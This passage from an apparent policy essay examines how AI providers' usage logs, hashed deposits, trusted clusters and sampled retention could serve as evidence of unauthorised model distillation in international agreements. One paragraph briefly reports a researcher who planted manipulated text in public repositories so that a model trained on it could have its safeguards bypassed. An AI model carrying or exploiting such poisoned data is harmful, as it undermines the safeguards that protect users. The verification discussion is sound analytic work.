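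The method shows that the record hasn't changed since the deposit, but not that it was true or complete at the time. The provider could reduce doubts about omissions by giving customers a signed receipt for each exchange, so that anyone whose exchange was missing from the log could prove it. Invented entries are harder to rule out. Customers could sign their queries, but in the dispute between A and B the signature would belong to the reseller. Signed proof that a particular model wrote an answer wouldn't help much either, because the provider can run the model whenever it likes.

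The log becomes much stronger evidence if the student developer also makes deposits. Shavit suggests that developers record a hash of their training data before a run begins. If the provider deposited its log in March, the student developer deposited its data in April, and an inspector later finds thousands of the same long passages in both, neither side could have invented the match afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster, without requiring the parties to trust the same processor, which could also help an inspector establish when the data arrived.

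State B could still argue that the laboratory picked up the text by accident, or that someone planted it. Mahmood describes a Western researcher who put manipulated text in public code repositories. DeepSeek later collected the text and trained R1 on it, which let the researcher bypass the model's safeguards. A provider could also leave its answers where a rival's crawler would find them. Both explanations become much less likely if the matching answers are all on one narrow subject and the inspector finds no copies on the web.

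### Auditors, customers and trade secrets

Someone has to compare the provider's log with the developer's files without showing either side the other's data. Shavit's trusted cluster could serve this purpose. The provider would load the disputed exchanges, the developer would load its training files, and a program that both sides had read would report only the share of exchanges that matched. The auditor should also load exchanges from unrelated customers as a control. If many of those matched too, the matches would be weak evidence of distillation.

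Baker and colleagues describe how security features in chips could protect both sides' data during such a test. The UK AI Security Institute has used an early version to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat current versions. A government that broke into the cluster might obtain a rival's training data, which would be worth far more to it than the answer about distillation.

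Choosing an auditor is as difficult as solving the technical problems. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors from the United States and China work at the training site and may not remove data or storage devices. Similar access to a provider's log would let foreign officials read questions from patients, lawyers and companies with no connection to the dispute. A neutral auditor could examine just the accounts named in a complaint, which would protect other customers. But the provider would then decide what the auditor saw, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the selection was fair.

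Longer retention would give auditors more evidence but reduce customers' privacy. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the text adds only on the order of 0.01% to the cost of running the model. They also suggest several ways to reduce the privacy risk, but some would work poorly for detecting distillation. Exempting customers with little data would exempt the small accounts that distillers use. Deleting text after a few days would often destroy the evidence before anyone recognised it.

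Storing a random sample, another of their suggestions, is much more promising. An outside body could choose the sample from the fingerprints without seeing the text, so the provider couldn't pick which exchanges to keep. A 1% sample would contain about 400 of the laboratory's 40,000 exchanges. If 100 of those answers appeared word for word in the laboratory's training files, coincidence would not be a plausible explanation. The provider would still delete 99% of all other customers' text. The method is weaker for very small transfers, since a 1% sample of 1,000 exchanges would contain only about ten.

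For customers with zero-retention agreements, the provider could keep fingerprints and delete the text. An inspector could then recognise an exact copy of an answer in a developer's files, but not an edited one. Fingerprints still carry some risk, because someone could guess a short or predictable answer and check the guess against them. A provider could prevent this by adding a secret value to each entry before computing its fingerprint, and revealing the value only to the auditor.

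### Main record, intelligence or supplement

The case for making usage logs the main record begins with narrow fine-tuning runs, which use so little compute that none of the main compute-monitoring proposals would reliably find them. The log records the transfer as it happens and indicates which ability the developer wants. A few companies run the strongest closed models, just as a few make the best chips, so an agreement would need only a few model providers to cooperate.

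That argument holds as long as the developer needs one of those closed models and queries it directly. If an open model is a good enough teacher, or if the developer can buy transcripts from someone else, the provider's usage logs will have no entry for the developer. An agreement that relied on logs would therefore work better against general-purpose developers seeking the newest abilities than against a small military project with modest needs.

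Others would treat the logs as intelligence and keep them out of verification. States have long used satellite images and intercepted messages to judge whether others were keeping agreements, without asking the accused to approve the source. Intelligence can be useful even if it is incomplete and comes from an interested party. A provider could warn its own government quickly, without opening its customers' conversations to foreign inspectors or explaining its detection methods. This approach is closest to how American providers and agencies use the logs today.

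However, other governments cannot check the warning. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among their six approaches to verification, but they note that such intelligence is harder for third parties to verify. A state that already distrusts the accused will probably believe the warning, and the accused will deny it. Neutral governments, whose support would matter for any collective penalty, would have to choose whom to trust.

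Using logs as a supplement avoids much of this problem, because a log then only has to justify an inspection, not serve as proof. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends the same sequence for smuggled chips: detection first, then an investigation if there is reason for suspicion, and enforcement only after investigators have confirmed a violation. For distillation, inspectors could use the log to decide which laboratory to visit, which weeks to ask about and what subject to look for. They could then request the transcripts of a few small training runs, instead of sampling most of a country's chips in the hope of finding one.

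Errors also do the least harm under this approach. Khilar calls query monitoring "a filter, not a wall", and ordinary benchmarking can look exactly like distillation. The accused laboratory loses some time if a false alarm leads to a request for clarification, but it may lose its suppliers before anyone discovers the mistake if the alarm leads directly to sanctions.

I find this the most convincing of the three uses, but inspectors would need the right to follow up a credible report about training far below the reporting threshold, and compute-based agreements may not provide it. Scher and colleagues' draft allows inspections in response to suspicion, but a council must approve them. That council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either country might be able to block an inspection of its own laboratory.
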